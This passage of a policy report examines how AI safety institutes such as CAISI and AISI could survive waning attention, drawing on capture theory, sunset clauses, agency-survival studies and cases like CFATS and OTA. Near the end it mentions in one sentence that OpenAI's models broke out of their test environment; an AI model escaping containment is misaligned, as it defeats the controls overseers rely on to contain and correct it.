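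This reply works better for money than for access to models. If software companies stop lobbying for a safety body's budget, security agencies or legislators can take their place. But under a voluntary arrangement, those allies can only press a developer to cooperate, because they do not have the models themselves. A legal right of access would make the body less dependent on developers' goodwill, so people who want it to have many allies still have a reason to support a statute.

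Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help build a British industry of firms that test AI systems, by developing Inspect as a common tool and helping to set the requirements for government contracts. An accreditation service could then certify the firms that meet them. This comes closer to the investments Patashnik had in mind, since a firm that had trained its staff and won contracts under those requirements would lose something if the government abandoned the requirements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want more research on subjects such as identifying and tracing AI agents.

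They acknowledge that supporting the testing industry is outside AISI's current remit and would need a political decision. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff, which they call its most critical asset. Carpenter's argument gives another reason for caution, because an agency's reputation depends on doing something unusually well, and a small institute that tried to serve everyone could lose the skill that made it worth defending.

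Some allies would take less effort to win. In a September 2026 letter to AISI's director, the MPs on the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that their July request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

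## The case against making the body permanent

Statutes, guaranteed budgets and powerful allies make a safety body harder to close. Some critics think this is a mistake, because nobody can know in advance whether the body will deserve its protection, and because the possibility of closure is one of the few things that keep a public body useful. The body may go on testing for the dangers of 2023 after others have become more serious. Companies may build their products around its early methods, which would make those methods hard to change even if they turn out to be wrong. The body may come to serve the companies it oversees, and its protections against opponents would then also block reformers.

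### How a regulator comes to serve its industry

Marver Bernstein, a Princeton political scientist, gave an early account of this decline in his 1955 book *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*. He thought American regulatory commissions went through a life cycle. Reformers campaign, often for decades, and win a law full of vague compromises. The young commission is eager but inexperienced, and it faces companies with better lawyers. Its supporters drift away because they think they have won. The commission then deals daily with the industry and almost nobody else, so its staff learn to avoid conflict. In old age it mostly protects established companies, and Congress loses interest in funding it, until a scandal or emergency brings new reformers.

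Bernstein also thought legal independence made the decline worse, because a commission cut off from the president and the parties had no political support when the industry pushed back. This complicates Moe's theory, since limits on political oversight could leave the agency without political support against the companies when attention fades.

Bernstein's cycle does not fit every agency. The US Food and Drug Administration gained its main powers over new drugs in 1938 and 1962, decades after the 1906 act, each time after a drug disaster.

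George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, doubted that regulators start out serving the public. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), he argued that industries usually seek regulation and get it designed for their own benefit. A government can pay subsidies, keep out new competitors, restrict rival products or fix prices. In return, an organised industry can give politicians votes and money. He cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not let in any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

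His argument depends on how unevenly a rule affects people. Suppose a rule costs 300 million people $1 each and gives three companies $100 million each. Hardly anyone would spend an evening studying the rule to save a dollar, but each company could sensibly spend millions lobbying for it. Public alarm can overcome this imbalance for a while, but the imbalance returns when the alarm fades.

Critics of AI policy have made versions of both arguments. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. That October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. LeCun was describing Stigler's barrier to competitors, although Meta was giving its models away and stood to lose from such rules.

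Other critics worry more about weak rules than strict ones. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who mainly feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation with the wrong priorities. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which questions policymakers discuss. The interviews recorded opinions and did not measure how much influence companies had. But a safety institute seems exposed to this kind of influence, because much of what it knows about new models comes from the companies that make them.

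### What it takes to prove capture

Daniel Carpenter, whose history of the Bureau of Chemistry supports the case for allies, has also argued that people allege regulatory capture too easily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture more strictly, as an industry repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, by its own intent and action. Anyone alleging capture therefore has to say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it in the industry's favour, and show that the industry intended and caused the shift. A decision that pleases a company is weak evidence of capture, because it may also be the right decision.

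Philip Wallach called this "an exceptionally demanding definition" in *What Is Regulatory Capture?* (New Rambler Review). He noted that the editors admit in a footnote that probably no case meets it without controversy. They thought the Civil Aeronautics Board of the early 1970s came closest.

In the same book, Moss and Carpenter distinguished weak capture from strong capture. Suppose a regulator free of undue influence would be worth 100 to the public. Capture is weak if industry pressure reduces this value to 60, since the public still gains from having the regulator, and strong if pressure reduces it to −20, since the public would be better off without one. Moss and Carpenter suspected that strong capture was far less common. Capture alone rarely justifies dismantling a whole system of regulation, according to an article on ProMarket, a website run by a research centre named after Stigler.

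A voluntary testing body imposes few burdens, so it would probably have to mislead people to do more harm than good. For example, ministers might conclude from its test results that a dangerous model was safe, or legislators might use its existence as an excuse to block stricter laws. Running too few tests or softening the language of its reports would usually be weak capture, which calls for reform rather than closure. However, a body could be under strong capture for years before anyone could prove it by Carpenter and Moss's standard. This is a good reason to schedule outside reviews rather than wait for an accusation.

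### The argument for an end date

A sunset clause ends a law or body on a set date unless the legislature renews it. William O. Douglas, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in the 1930s, recalled advising Franklin Roosevelt to abolish every new agency after ten years, because agencies did their creative work early or not at all. Colorado passed the first general US sunset law in 1976. Texas followed in 1977. Its legislature now reviews most state agencies about every twelve years and has to pass a law to keep each one.

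Such a clause requires a captured agency's defenders to get a bill past every veto point to keep it open, when otherwise its opponents would have to do so to close it. The deadline should also make legislators look at a subject that they would otherwise ignore in a lull. A temporary body is also easier to create, since doubters can vote for it as an experiment. This is useful for AI, where legislators disagree about the risks and the technology changes every few months.

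The Trump administration has applied the idea to energy rules. Chemical Facility Security News' *FERC Sends ‘Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting’ Final Rule to OMB* (2026) describes a plan by the federal energy regulator to add conditional end dates to some of its regulations. The executive order behind the plan allows extensions of up to five years at a time.

The argument depends on legislators using the deadline to examine the body and renewing it if it is doing well. Neither happened with the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), an American programme that expired in 2023.

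### How one senator ended chemical-site inspections

The Department of Homeland Security set up CFATS in 2007 to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or attacking the sites that held them. Companies had to report if they held more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals, and officials then decided which sites were high-risk. In 2023, about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities were classed as high-risk, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Each high-risk site had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years. The programme belonged to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which has no connection with CAISI.

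Congress had extended CFATS four times. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two more years. The day before CFATS was due to expire, Gary Peters, the Democrat who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, asked the Senate to pass the House bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it.

In the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), Paul complained that "we tend to reauthorize things without ever examining whether they work", and that the committee had held no hearing on CFATS since its last renewal. He thought insurers and the companies' own interests would keep the sites secure, and that big companies liked such rules because they kept smaller ones out. He offered to let the extension pass if the Senate attached his bill requiring a check of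 every new proposal for overlap with existing programmes. Peters refused to tie the extension to an unrelated bill. The Senate soon left for its recess, and the programme lapsed on 28 July.

Some of Paul's criticism was fair. In 2021 GAO compared CFATS with eight other federal programmes and found that six had some overlapping requirements for certain sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). GAO also found possible gaps, because the law exempted some kinds of facility. A proper review could have dealt with both problems. But four renewals had passed without settling them, and at the fifth deadline the programme closed after a short exchange on the Senate floor, although almost nobody had voted to close it.

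The inspectors immediately lost the power to visit sites under the programme, make companies report their chemicals or enforce security plans, according to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet*. A union official told Bloomberg Government that the roughly 100 inspectors still had jobs but were working on a separate voluntary programme (*Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*). Before the lapse, inspectors had carried out about 160 inspections a month and found security gaps in more than a third, CISA wrote some months later. At that rate, they would have found gaps on more than 600 visits a year.

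The lapse also ended checks of workers and visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot search themselves. The programme was vetting about 500,000 people when it ended. It had identified 13 people on the list over roughly eight years, at a cost of about $500,000 a year, or about $300,000 per match. A review should assess whether that is good value. A match does not mean that someone was planning an attack, but one insider at the wrong site could do enormous harm.

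Three years later, Congress has not restored CFATS, and the voluntary replacement has shrunk. GAO counted 214 active CISA staff working on chemical security in September 2024 and 52 a year later, though the number of authorized posts had barely changed. The immediate cause was the Trump administration's wider cuts to the federal workforce, but the lapse had made these staff easier to cut. A budget document quoted by Chemical Facility Security News (2026) gave the end of CFATS as a reason for removing $40 million and 178 posts. GAO recommended that CISA offer voluntary vetting, but the department refused, citing legal and privacy problems.

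Paul's claim that companies would protect themselves is also now hard to check. CISA told GAO that it had never assessed the effects of ending the programme, and it no longer keeps the old inspection data in a usable form. GAO did not attribute any attack to the lapse, but it showed that the closure removed much of the evidence a later review would need.

Paul's claim that large companies like regulation raises the question of whether CFATS was captured. Dow, BASF and the main chemical trade associations had supported its renewal. But industry support alone does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, and much of that support has a simpler explanation. The companies and associations that GAO interviewed said their most serious loss was the watchlist checks. A wish to keep out smaller competitors does not explain why large companies miss these checks, because a voluntary vetting service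 would put no burden on those competitors.

### A law that keeps expiring

Paul has also held up renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share information about cyber threats with the government or each other. It had a ten-year sunset clause and expired on 30 September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025).

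In November 2025, Congress revived the law until 30 January 2026 (Cybersecurity Dive). It then lapsed for a few days before a spending law enacted on 3 February extended it to the end of September (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*). Another stopgap moved the deadline to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

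Paul, who now chairs the homeland security committee, wants any long renewal to include limits on government contact with social media companies about users' speech. Starks reported that 35 business groups had asked Congress to put a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill (*Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). The House version of the bill contained an extension of that length, but the Senate version did not.

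These lapses have done less visible damage than the end of CFATS. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but he thought the uncertainty might be discouraging new organisations from starting. He also wanted Congress to update the law's definitions for AI, and suggested a medium-term renewal to give it time. So a ten-year-old technology law did need revision, as supporters of sunset clauses would expect, but Congress has mostly responded to the deadline by extending the old text.

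The end dates may help explain why Congress keeps reviving one law but has not revived the other. The information-sharing law expired at the end of the government's financial year, so Congress could attach renewals to spending bills that it had to pass anyway. CFATS expired in late July, when no such bill was available. According to Chemical Facility Security News (2023), the House bill of 2023 had an end date that would have suited later spending bills, but a committee changed it to another July date. However, a law renewed through a spending bill can lapse whenever the government shuts down.

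### Ending by default or reviewing by default

A legislature can require a review of a body without making the body's existence depend on the result. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office had enough powers and resources, but the Office does not close if the evaluation is late or nobody acts on it.

| | Sunset clause | Compulsory review |
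|---|---|---|
| If legislators do nothing | The body closes | The body continues |
| Who gains bargaining power | Anyone who can block a renewal | Anyone who can block a reform |
| Main danger in a lull | Losing a useful body | Keeping an outdated or captured one |

Legislators will most likely do nothing during a lull, so it matters a great deal whether the body survives by default. Moe points out that an agency can live forever if no new law passes. Under a sunset clause it closes unless a new law passes, so anyone who can block a bill can kill the agency, even without objecting to its work. In 2017 the lieutenant governor of Texas, Dan Patrick, held up a bill needed to keep the state's medical board open in order to get votes on unrelated laws, and the governor had to call a special session. An AI company that disliked a safety body could look for one sympathetic legislator with the same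 power to block renewal, which is a reason for concern about the sunset clause in the House bill on CAISI.

Frequent renewal deadlines make a body more likely to lapse. If each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, a body that needs renewal every two years has about a 66% chance of lasting a decade, because it must be renewed four times. A body with five-year terms needs only one renewal, so its chance is 90%.

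A compulsory review is safer for the body but easier to ignore. In February 2025, CISA drafted an assessment of risks to the chemical industry under a directive from Joe Biden. By May 2026, the assessment had no publication date because the new administration was still reviewing the directive. The last completed assessment dated from 2015. A legislature could reduce this problem by putting the review in a statute, assigning it to an outside auditor with access to the body's records, and requiring a vote on the recommendations. It could also attach end dates to particular tests and technical thresholds, because these become outdated much faster than the need for a testing body.

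Even with a review clause, a captured body would stay open until legislators voted to close it. They sometimes do, as when the 1978 airline deregulation law set 1 January 1985 as the end date for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which closed on schedule. But by the time the law passed, the board had been keeping new major airlines out for forty years.

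## Whether a statute protects an agency

The Civil Aeronautics Board lasted 46 years, which is a long time for an American agency. More than half of the federal agencies founded between 1946 and 1997 had closed by 1997, and the median lifespan up to then was ten years.

Agencies backed by a statute last longer than other agencies, as we would expect if Moe was right about veto points. It is much harder to say how much of the difference comes from the statute itself. Some agencies have closed while their statutes were still in force, because Congress stopped funding them.

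### Why the early studies disagreed

Herbert Kaufman, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, published the first systematic count of how many government agencies survive in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). He listed the organisations inside the US executive departments in 1923 and looked for them again in 1973. Of the 175 on the first list, 27 had gone, or about 15%. He concluded that agencies were very durable, though not immortal.

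A generation later, Lewis (2002) came to almost the opposite view in *The Politics of Agency Termination*. Of the 426 agencies founded between 1946 and 1997 and listed in the government's official manual, he found that 251 had ended. That is 59%, although the article prints 62%.

Much of the gap comes from Kaufman's sample. An agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973 is on neither of his lists. Suppose a government founds 100 agencies in 1940 and closes 60 of them by 1970. Someone who compares 1923 with 1973 will see 40 new agencies and no closures. Kaufman also looked only inside the executive departments, where agencies may be safer than elsewhere.

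The definition of "ended" also matters. Lewis counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions all changed, even if many of its staff carried on, but not if it only changed its name or moved whole to another department. The government closes organisations far more often than it stops doing their work. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining duties to a new Surface Transportation Board. By Lewis's definition, CAISI has never ended, because it has changed its name twice but stayed inside NIST.

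### How much longer agencies with a law last

Researchers usually measure the danger to an agency with a hazard rate, the chance that it closes in a given year if it has survived until then. Lewis found that agencies created by statute had about half the hazard rate of agencies created by executive action.

Two years later, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) looked at other kinds of protection in nearly the same set of agencies. A statute raised an agency's chance of lasting fifteen years by 10 to 15 percentage points, and of lasting fifty years by 20 to 30 points. Three other features were also associated with longer lives.

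| Feature | Chance of lasting 50 years with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from normal White House budget review | About 60% | About 20% |
| Regulatory work | About 48% | About 25% |
| Leaders with fixed terms | About 35% | About 25% |

The result for fixed terms was the weakest statistically. Agencies headed by a board or commission, with no other protection, tended to have shorter lives. Lewis suggested that commissions are easier targets because they have a reputation for being slow and inefficient.

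Lewis thought Moe's veto points were only half the explanation. He thought Congress is also less inclined to close an agency whose decisions it likes. If the president has little control over an agency, its policies should stay closer to what the median member of Congress wants. Lewis had no measure of agencies' policies, so he assumed this link rather than testing it.

The 2002 study also found that a president from a different party than the one in office at the agency's creation raised the hazard rate by about 67%. The rate roughly doubled when one party held both Congress and the presidency. Combined, these estimates imply that a statutory agency facing both conditions has about 1.6 times the risk of a non-statutory agency facing neither.

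### Why the correlation is weak evidence

An agency that many people want is more likely to get a statute, and it's also more likely to survive without one. Agencies with statutes could therefore survive much more often than those without, even if statutes had no effect. Imagine 100 agencies with strong support, of which 70 will survive, and 100 with weak support, of which 30 will survive. If Congress gives statutes to 80 of the strongly supported agencies and 20 of the weakly supported ones, and the statutes make no difference to survival, then 62% of the agencies with statutes will survive, against 38% of those without. A researcher who did not know how much support each agency had would attribute the 24-point difference to the statutes.

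Lewis knew about this objection and adjusted for the kind of work each agency did, whether it had its own line in the budget, and whether different parties held Congress and the presidency when it began. Agencies created by statute still tended to last longer. But he had no data on how much support each agency had from the people it served, which Carpenter considers decisive and which Lewis himself wrote in a footnote would be the ideal measure.

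The figures could also understate how much a statute protects an agency. De Figueiredo's theory predicts that groups which rarely win power will work hardest to protect their agencies, so some statutes would go to unusually vulnerable agencies. The first bias seems likely to be larger, though, because a group needs considerable support to pass a law at all. It is therefore safer to treat a halving of the risk as a generous estimate.

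A more basic problem with applying the figures to AI is that Lewis left out research institutions, advisory bodies and offices too small to be listed in the government manual. A testing centre the size of CAISI might not have qualified for the study.

### The dangerous years

In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found that an agency's risk of being ended rises at first, peaks at around five years and then falls. They studied 395 of the agencies in Lewis's data, 227 of which had ended. Political scientists used to assume that the risk was highest at the start and fell steadily as an agency gained supporters.

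The proposed explanation is that politicians know little about a new agency and learn about it mostly from rare events, such as a scandal or an accident. Closing an agency is expensive and almost impossible to undo, so politicians wait until they have learned enough to decide. An agency that survives this period has usually given them no strong reason to close it.

One of their models gives the hazard rate *h* at age *t* as follows, where *m* is the median lifetime and *k* sets the shape of the curve:

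*h*(*t*) = (*k*/*m*) × (*t*/*m*)^(*k* − 1) ÷ [1 + (*t*/*m*)^*k*]

If *k* is 1 or less, the risk only falls. Carpenter and Lewis's estimate corresponds to a *k* of about 1.35, so the risk rises and then falls, peaking at about 46% of the median lifetime. For a type of agency with a median life of ten years, the yearly risk is about 5.8% at the end of the first year, peaks at about 7.6% between four and five years, and falls to about 3.7% at thirty years. The peak is not very steep, and its timing is uncertain. In their most flexible model, the data showed no clear difference in risk between the second and fifth years.

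At three years old, CAISI and AISI are close to the riskiest age on this pattern. At this age, one serious mistake, or one widely reported failure to spot a dangerous model, could also have a lasting effect on what politicians think of them.

Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were safer when the government was running a large deficit. Closing an agency costs money in the short run, for severance pay, moving its duties and buying off its defenders, even though politicians usually say they are closing agencies to save money. A centre with a budget of $10 million would be cheap to close, so a deficit would give it little protection.

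### British bodies and a change of government

Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, followed 723 British public bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. Of these, 420 (58%) ended, almost exactly Lewis's American figure, even though agencies should find it harder to survive in Britain, where a government with a majority can repeal almost any law. They counted mergers and replacements as endings because, in their view, a new body has to earn its reputation again.

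Greasley and Hanretty expected new governments to close bodies that their opponents had set up, but the political distance between the founding government and the current one had practically no effect on a body's risk of being closed. The kind of work a body did mattered much more. Regulators faced about half the yearly risk of bodies that represented consumers or other groups. They had predicted this lower risk for regulators, reasoning that closing one makes a government's promises to investors and the public less believable.

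They offered several explanations for why party had no apparent effect. Governments may hold back from closing bodies because they expect their opponents to retaliate later, which is close to de Figueiredo's argument about evenly matched parties. Or the bodies may adapt to each new government enough that it has no need to close them. The second possibility is worrying for a safety tester, because it would mean that some of these bodies survived by giving up part of their independence.

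An agency can survive a threat but lose some of its responsibilities, as the Food Standards Agency did. Tony Blair's government set it up in 2000, after a decade of food scares, to take food safety away from a ministry that also promoted farming. In 2010 the press reported that the new coalition government was thinking of abolishing it. The government kept the agency but took away its responsibility for checking that food matched its description and for labelling, on which it had argued against retailers' interests. Three years later, investigators found horse meat in ready meals sold as beef. The National Audit Office and the chair of the relevant parliamentary committee both linked the scandal to the 2010 changes.

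The study does not isolate the effect of a statute. Greasley and Hanretty put non-ministerial departments, which Parliament creates by law, in the same category as executive bodies that often have no act of their own. They also left out organisations that work directly under ministers, as AISI does. Ministers seem to close some organisations of this kind that earlier ministers created, particularly those that get a lot of press coverage. If so, ministers might be less likely to close a body like AISI when attention fades, even though it would also lose some of its defenders.

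### An office that lost its money and kept its law

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by statute in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. Six senators and six representatives governed the office, half from each party. Over 23 years it produced about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. In its last years it cost roughly $20 million a year.

The agency was well protected on paper. It had its own statute, and because it belonged to Congress, the White House could not cut its budget request. In Lewis's data, agencies with these features tended to last longer.

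In November 1994 the Republicans won control of both houses of Congress for the first time in forty years, after promising to shrink the government. They started with Congress's own budget, where a cut would show their willingness to make sacrifices themselves. The party's leaders presented closing OTA as a saving. But according to Carpenter and Lewis, many Republicans also resented the office for moving into subjects beyond its original charter, such as health care. Some had disliked it since the 1980s, when its reports cast doubt on Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles.

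Some Republicans supported the office. Amo Houghton, a congressman from New York, persuaded the House to vote for a smaller version of it, but the Senate refused, and the final spending bill paid only for shutting it down. OTA closed on 29 September 1995.

The 1972 act that created the Office of Technology Assessment is still in force. The office's opponents didn't need to repeal it, because they could close the office by leaving it out of one year's budget. The need to get a bill through both houses usually protects a statute, but here it worked against the office, since its supporters had to pass one to keep it open.

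The surviving law has some value, since Congress could reopen OTA just by funding it. In 2019, House appropriators proposed $6 million to restart the office, but the final budget left the money out. That same year, GAO expanded its own science and technology team, which took over some of OTA's old work and made a revival look less urgent. No attempt to revive the office under the law has succeeded in more than thirty years.

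OTA's weakness may have been the kind of supporters it had. *Policy networks and the US congressional efforts to terminate* (2012) compares it with three other agencies that Congress tried to close in the 1980s and 1990s. The Civil Aeronautics Board and the Interstate Commerce Commission also closed, while the National Endowment for the Arts survived. The article argues that a lively network of supporters helps an agency resist closure. The endowment gave grants to museums, theatres and orchestras across the country, which could complain to their own representatives. OTA mostly served congressional committees, which had new leaders after the election. The endowment still lost about 40% of its budget. Four cases can't settle what protects an agency, but all four agencies had statutes and three of them closed.

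An AI safety body would resemble OTA more than the endowment. It would produce technical advice for a small number of officials, and some of that advice is bound to annoy a future majority.

### A board that Congress keeps paying for

The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, usually called the Chemical Safety Board, investigates explosions and leaks at American chemical plants and refineries. Like air accident investigators, it looks for causes, publishes reports and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone. Congress created it in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990.

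For the first seven years the law had almost no effect. The board had no operating budget, and it did not start work until January 1998.

Since then, presidents have been more interested in closing the board than Congress has. Donald Trump's first administration proposed ending its funding in the budgets for 2018, 2019 and 2020, but Congress funded the board each time. In 2025, his second administration proposed closing it by 30 September 2026, arguing that the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace safety regulator, OSHA, could do the same work. Congress again kept the board open, with another one-year budget of about $14 million in a spending law passed in January 2026.

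The board's statute helped protect it because a president who wants to close a statutory body has to persuade Congress, and members of both parties have chemical plants in their districts. If the board had been created by executive order, the first of these proposals could have ended it. OTA's statute gave it no such protection, since Congress itself wanted to close it.

The threats have still done some damage. The official who audits the board warned in 2018 that proposals to close it made it harder to recruit and keep staff. Vacancies did more harm. The law provides for five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, but from May 2020 until early 2022 the board had just one. It still had its statute and its funding, but it fell far behind with its investigations and was well short of doing its job. Later members cleared the backlog.

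### Protection from dismissal

American laws have often protected an agency's leaders as well as the agency itself. The usual clause gives them a fixed term and lets the president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Lawyers call this for-cause protection. Disagreement about policy is not a cause, so the head of a protected agency could publish a finding that the president disliked and keep the job.

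The Supreme Court accepted this arrangement in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*. It ruled that Franklin Roosevelt had wrongly dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Dozens of agencies with similar clauses relied on that decision. The Court had been narrowing it for years, and in 2020 it struck down the clause protecting the single director who ran the consumer finance bureau.

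In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service did not fit his administration's priorities, and he did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended that order and took the case.

On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the FTC's protection from dismissal violates the Constitution, and it overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, who answers to the voters for how officials use it and so must be able to remove them. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, and Roberts considered all of this plainly executive.

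Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal and that the founders disagreed about it. She predicted chaos as courts worked out which other officials had lost their protection.

The ruling directly concerns only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, and upheld its governors' protection in a separate case on the same day because of the bank's distinct history. It did not settle the position of certain specialised courts, or of "inferior officers", who work under the head of a department.

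Under the ruling, the more power an AI safety body has over companies, the less Congress can protect its leaders from removal. A new commission that licensed AI models or fined developers would be executive in the Court's sense, so Congress could not shield its members. A body that only tested models by agreement and published the results might fall outside the ruling, because the Court described executive power as carrying out a congressional mandate "against private parties", and voluntary testing arguably doesn't do that. No court has decided the point. A possible test case is the Chemical Safety Board, whose statute has the same for-cause clause as the FTC's. The board can demand documents and require companies to report accidents, which may be enough to count as executive power.

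The decision did not directly affect CAISI, whose director never had this protection. But it rules out one design that CAISI's supporters might have asked for. It also makes Lewis's figure for fixed terms a poor guide to the future, because the agencies he studied operated while those protections were valid.

Losing for-cause protection may matter less than it seems. Research that Lewis cites found that new presidents gained control of the National Labor Relations Board in about two years despite the protection, by filling seats as they became vacant. The protection mostly delayed that control, although two years is long enough to finish an investigation.

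Congress still has other tools, and the Congressional Research Service lists several, including Senate confirmation of more officials, a minimum number of members before a commission can act, and a rule that important decisions need more than a bare majority. A supermajority rule on a body with members from both parties would stop the president's side from acting alone, but it would also let a minority block a warning about a dangerous model. Requiring a minimum number of members can also prevent a body from acting. After Trump dismissed a member of the labour board in January 2025, the board had too few members to decide cases for most of that year. When attention fades, vacancies like these could go unfilled for a long time simply because nobody is in a hurry to fill them.

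A simpler safeguard would be to write the duty to publish into the statute. The law could require a safety body to release every completed evaluation within, for example, ninety days, except for details that would help an attacker. A new director could still delay or weaken the work, but hiding a finished report would be illegal.

### A British institute that lost its department

AISI has already been through the kind of upheaval that should threaten a body with no statute. Rishi Sunak's government created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the institute, in 2023. On 22 July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, announced that he was breaking up the department. It "existed until 2026", according to the government's page *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. The Institute for Government, a think tank, described a three-way split in which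 science went to an enlarged business department and most digital policy to the culture department. AISI went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, so AISI's description of itself as part of the science department is out of date.

Burnham did not need an act of Parliament for any of this, because British prime ministers can create, merge and close departments largely as they like.

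Before the announcement, the trade association techUK and the Startup Coalition wrote to Burnham to warn that splitting up work such as the institute's "risks slowing momentum and investment", pharmaphorum's *New UK PM shuts down science and tech department* reported. Two weeks after the announcement, a committee of MPs was still asking ministers where the department's teams would end up, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026).

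The institute also lacked the law that was supposed to secure it. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the planned bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. The government postponed the bill in 2025 and later shelved it, although calls for a new regulator have since revived the question.

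Within about two years, AISI lost its promised statute, its department and the prime minister it had been working for. It carried on, and in October the government promised it more money. This is good evidence that a body can survive a reorganisation without a law if the people in charge want what it provides. It is much weaker evidence that a body can survive when attention fades, because Burnham made the change in the same month that OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, when closing a safety institute would have been very hard to defend. A prime minister in a quieter year could have closed it with the same kind of announcement.

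The move may also affect the institute's independence. It is now close to the prime minister, which should make its warnings easier to deliver. But the Cabinet Office is also responsible for the government's AI strategy and for increasing the civil service's use of AI, and its new AI Taskforce is meant to find opportunities for growth. If the institute found a serious fault in a system the government was introducing across the public sector, it would be reporting on its own department's project.

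### A research agency with ten guaranteed years

Parliament can make a public body harder to close. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds ambitious scientific projects that may well fail. Ministers thought it needed time, because an early run of failures would otherwise tempt a later government to close it. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 therefore lets a minister dissolve ARIA by regulations, but not before February 2032, ten years after the act became law.

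A similar clause would suit an AI safety body. Ten years would cover the period in which Carpenter and Lewis found the highest risk. It would also cover at least two general elections, so a government that had lost interest could not close the body as part of a routine reshuffle. Unlike a sunset clause, it would leave the body in place after ten years if nobody acted.

A government with a majority could repeal the act at any time, but it would need a bill, a debate in both houses and some public explanation of why it was breaking a ten-year promise. AISI has no such protection. Forcing the government to argue its case in public may be the most useful thing a British statute can do for a body that few people are watching.

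The act gives ARIA's funding much less protection. It allows ministers to make grants to the agency but sets no minimum, so a government that had lost interest could leave it open until 2032 with very little to spend.

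## Whether multi-year and independent public funding protects an agency

OTA closed because Congress left it out of one year's budget. Governments can give an agency steadier funding in several ways, which differ mainly in who can take the money back.

### Kinds of public money

| Form | How it works | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Congress votes money that the agency must commit within the financial year, which ends on 30 September | Congress, by not voting for more |
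| Money available for several years | Congress votes once, and the agency has longer to commit the money, sometimes with no deadline | Congress, by passing a law to cancel what is left |
| Advance appropriation | Congress votes now for money that the agency can use in a later year | Congress, by passing a law before or after the money becomes available |
| Mandatory funding | A permanent law supplies money every year without a new vote | Congress, by changing that law |
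| British spending settlement | The Treasury agrees a department's budget for about three years | The Treasury, without any new law |

Giving an agency longer to spend its money doesn't guarantee it more money in later years. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft bill, would give the government's trade agency $590 million for 2027 and let it keep $102 million of this until September 2028. But the agency would still have to ask Congress for its 2028 budget. If a testing centre received $10 million with no deadline and then nothing more, it could run for two years at half strength. That might be enough to finish a project, but it wouldn't keep a team employed through ten years of low public attention.

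Advance appropriations provide an agency with money for a later year. Since 2010, Congress has approved most of the money for veterans' medical care a year ahead, so veterans' hospitals can stay open when a budget dispute shuts down other parts of the government.

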